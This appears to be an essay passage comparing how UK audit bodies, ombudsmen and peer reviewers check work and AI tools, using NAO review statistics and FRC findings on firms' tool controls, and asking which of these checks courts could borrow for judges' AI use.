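The typical AI error in a court order is an invented precedent, which a reader can try to look up. Audits cite few precedents, so AI errors in them are harder to check this way. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, published *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) for private audit firms. The guidance lists five faults in the output of language models: fabrications, omissions, distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies.

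In one of its examples, an auditor asks a tool to assess a company's financial controls one at a time and then give an overall verdict. Each control may be well designed, and the tool may assess each one correctly. But if several controls depend on the same weakness, such as one manager's password, the tool will overstate how safe the company is, because nobody asked it to look for shared weaknesses.

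A correct output can also mislead. The guidance describes a tool that checks contracts for leases and summarises any lease terms it finds. An auditor may assume the summary covers the whole contract and overlook an unusual penalty clause. Checking the summary against the lease terms would not reveal the mistake, so the auditor has to know what the tool was set up to leave out.

For an ombudsman, the riskiest use of AI is probably deciding which complaints to investigate. Suppose a tool summarises a 300-page complaint about a hospital and omits the date on which a doctor first received a test result. The delay then looks like three days instead of three months, so the ombudsman declines to investigate and no investigator opens the file. If the case had gone ahead, an investigator would probably have found the mistake in the records.

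To measure how often complaints are wrongly rejected, a second investigator could re-examine a random sample of rejected complaints without the tool. Checking only completed investigations would miss all of these errors.

### Who checks the checkers

In a peer review, an audit office invites auditors from another country to examine its work. The two offices normally agree in advance on the subject and which files the reviewers will see. The reviewers can criticise a finding but cannot change it, because under INTOSAI's Mexico Declaration an audit office decides the content of its own reports. The reviewers know the work and are independent of the government being audited. But the office under review chooses them, and their own office may be reviewed next. To check an AI tool, foreign reviewers could repeat part of a closed audit by hand and compare their findings with those of the team that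 used the tool.

An audit office also needs an auditor for its own accounts. In the UK, the Public Accounts Commission, a parliamentary body, appoints the auditor of the National Audit Office (NAO) after advice from a committee of the NAO's board. The same auditor also does a value-for-money review of the NAO each year on an agreed subject. In March 2025 the commission agreed that the next review should cover governance. The reviewers found the NAO's governance effective and recommended no improvements. Their review covered how the office runs itself and gave them no power over what it reports about government departments.

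The *SAI independence checklist* from PASAI, an association of Pacific audit offices, advises audit offices to be willing to account fully for the resources they use in return for more independence.

The Venice Principles allow only a narrower financial audit of ombudsmen, which may cover whether their spending was legal but not their choice of priorities. An auditor could therefore examine whether an ombudsman broke procurement law when buying an AI tool, but not whether the money would have been better spent on two more investigators. This restriction prevents a government from using an audit to punish an ombudsman for investigating the police, but it also prevents the auditor from using this audit to check whether an expensive tool works.

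Peer review can fill that gap. An ombudsman can invite colleagues from other countries to read closed complaints and judge whether the office handled them well. Because the Venice Commission bans instructions to ombudsmen, the ombudsman must remain free to reject the reviewers' advice, but could decide to reopen a complaint. Giving reviewers access to files is more delicate than in an audit office, because the Venice Principles give ombudsmen a right to documents that may be legally privileged or confidential. A patient who gave the ombudsman medical records did not agree to share them with foreign reviewers, so the reviewers should normally receive copies without names.

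The most detailed check is the quality review of individual files. The NAO's own reviewers carry out "hot" reviews of financial audits before anyone signs the audit report, while the team can still correct mistakes, and "cold" reviews afterwards, when it is too late to change that report. The Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the NAO, keeps the legal power to decide how to report results to Parliament.

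### A year of reviews at the NAO

The National Audit Office also lets outsiders review its work. Financial Reporting Council inspectors examine some of its financial audits, and three external organisations assess its value-for-money reports.

| Review | Who reviewed | Met the standard | Previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial audits, after completion | FRC | 6 of 7 (86%) | 100% |
| Financial audits, after completion, on the FRC's scope | NAO staff | 19 of 25 (76%) | 71% |
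| The same 25 audits, on the NAO's broader standard | NAO staff | 17 of 25 (68%) | 71% |
| Financial audits, before signature | NAO staff | 27 of 34 (79%) | 85% |
| Value-for-money reports, after publication | NAO staff | 10 of 12 (83%) | Not compared here |
| Value-for-money reports, after publication | External organisations | 19 of 20 (95%) | Not compared here |

On paper, the NAO was stricter with itself than the external reviewers were, partly because the two groups examined different things. The broader standard for financial audits includes the work behind the opinion on regularity, which is whether public bodies spent money as Parliament intended. Two audits passed on the FRC's scope but failed when the reviewers added this work. For value-for-money reports, the NAO's reviewers compared the conclusions with the underlying evidence, while the external organisations assessed the reports'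 clarity, methods, graphics and statistics. Someone who reads only a report will find it hard to notice evidence it omits.

The numbers are too small to prove that this made a difference. Three of the 32 value-for-money reviews found a report below standard. If both groups of reviewers had been equally strict, there would still have been about a 31 per cent chance of at least two of the three falling among the NAO's 12. The FRC's result is also uncertain. A single audit accounts for the fall from 100 per cent, and if the seven audits were a random sample, the 95 per cent Wilson confidence interval for the true pass rate would run from 49 to 97 per cent.

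The row for audits before signature should be read differently, because a low pass rate at this stage may mean that the reviewers are doing their job. In seven of the 34 audits, they wanted more than limited improvements, and the teams still had time to make them.

The inspectors also look at how the NAO manages quality overall. In December 2023 and December 2024, the NAO's own monitoring showed that it needed to do more. In December 2025, the NAO concluded for the first time that it had reasonable assurance of meeting its objectives. After an inspection in spring 2026, the FRC agreed that the NAO had made "significant progress" but said it still needed to make improvements.

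In September 2024 the National Audit Office (NAO) lent a director to a Treasury office that worked on value for money, although the NAO audits the Treasury. The secondment lasted 14 months, longer than the ethical standard of the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) allows. The NAO reported the breach to the FRC and disclosed the arrangements in its audit report on the Treasury's accounts, but it still maintains that the length was necessary. The FRC's standard thus protected the NAO's independence from the NAO's own decision, without giving the FRC any say over the Treasury audit.

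None of these figures measures the effect of AI, and there are too few reviews to measure it. If a tool raised the share of good audits from 76 to 86 per cent, the NAO would have to review about 240 audits done with the tool and 240 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. At 25 cold reviews a year, this would take about 19 years. The NAO would learn more from a test using closed files with errors planted in them.

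### Private firms and their tools

Private auditors must be independent of the companies they audit, yet a regulator can open their files and criticise their professional judgment. The FRC (2025) published lessons from two annual rounds of inspections covering the audits of the twelve largest firms. If access to files were enough to reveal whether AI improves decisions, one would expect these inspections to reveal it.

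The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how the six largest firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) approve automated tools for use in audits. Some of these tools used AI, for example to pick out unusual transactions. Generative AI was limited at the time to assistants such as chatbots. All six firms tested tools before use, but none formally monitored how the tools affected audit quality. They mostly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage software licences.

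The FRC collected its evidence in 2024, and the firms said they were looking to develop this kind of monitoring, so their practice may have improved since. The finding still weakens one argument for reading judges' chatbot logs, that nobody can know whether a tool helps without watching people use it. These firms owned the tools, employed the users and held the files, yet did not know whether the tools helped. A record of use cannot replace an experiment, because it does not show how the same audit would have turned out without the tool.

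The firms were better at controlling the tools themselves. Two required the person responsible for each tool to confirm every year whether it had changed in a way that required retesting. One retested every tool at least every three years, even if it had not changed. But only two recorded a tool's limitations on the form that certified it, and some older tools had never gone through formal certification. The firms generally did not check whether teams used only approved tools. They relied on blocking downloads and removing outdated versions.

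### What courts could borrow

Courts could adopt the tool controls almost unchanged, because they cover software, not decisions. Each tool would have a named owner, a date for its next test, and a page listing what it does badly. The owner would report any change of model and confirm once a year that the page was still accurate. A court could publish this information alongside a list like GAO's, which describes what each tool does and its stage, from idea to daily use. This could tell a litigant, for example, that the court's summarising tool performs poorly on scanned documents, without revealing anything about the judge.

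The NAO's figures are also a good model for reporting. They include the number of files as well as the percentage, and they show how the result changes under a broader standard. A court could likewise report its citation checks for existence and for support side by side, so that readers don't mistake a high score on existence, the easier check, for a high score on both.

Courts could also use the right to comment, in a narrower form. A judge could send both sides a draft and ask them only to correct names, quotations and citations. The lawyers in the Mississippi case would have spotted the nonexistent plaintiffs before the order took effect. Some lawyers would try to reargue the case, so the judge should ignore anything beyond factual errors. Urgent orders often cannot wait for comments, and people without a lawyer may not know which errors to look for.

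Choosing the reviewer is more difficult. It makes sense for Parliament to appoint the NAO's auditor, because the NAO works for Parliament. But if a legislature appointed the reviewer of courts' AI tools and chose the subject each year, it could pick the immigration court's tools for review during a dispute over deportations. For courts, a panel of judges elected by their colleagues, together with outside specialists, would be better, with a timetable set several years ahead. Foreign judges could join the panel, as foreign auditors do in a peer review.

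### Where judges differ

A hot review works in an audit office because the report belongs to the institution. A reviewer can question a draft conclusion, the team can rewrite it, and the auditor general remains responsible for the result. In a court, the parties are entitled to a decision by the judge who heard them. If a reviewer at headquarters persuaded the judge to change the outcome, someone who never heard the witnesses would have influenced the judgment, and the losing side would have had no chance to reply to the reviewer. A checker outside chambers should therefore see only a list of citations to look up.

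Judges also should not keep their AI conversations in a file for reviewers, although auditors reasonably might. Auditors document their evidence so that others can see how it supports the conclusion. In a judgment, the written reasons show this to the parties and the appeal court, while deliberative secrecy protects the drafts.

Judges should also avoid the NAO's practice of asking the people it audits what they think of its work. In its surveys, 91 per cent of senior officials rated its financial audits as good, and 72 per cent said the same of its value-for-money work. Such surveys can reveal confusing requests or missed deadlines. But half the parties in a court lose, and a judge who wanted good ratings would have a reason to please the party that appears most often, which may be the government.

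The greatest difference between audit offices and courts is that an audit office's errors are easier to correct. The office can publish a correction, and a minister who has not yet acted on the report can ignore the faulty part. By the time an error in a judgment is found, the judgment may already have ended a tenancy or sent somebody to prison. This is a reason for stronger checks on the tools that judges use and the text they publish. For the same reason, problems found by those checks should go to an appeal court, which can hear both sides, rather than to a reviewer who can quietly ask for a different answer.

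Ombudsmen fall between judges and auditors general. They deal with disputes between a person and a public body, as a judge might, but normally only recommend a remedy. An ombudsman can safely let peers examine how staff used AI in a closed complaint, because the ombudsman can reopen it and nobody has lost a legal right. In countries where an audit institution's findings are enforceable judgments, the members who make them need the same protection for their drafts and AI conversations as judges do, even if their colleagues open theirs to inspection.
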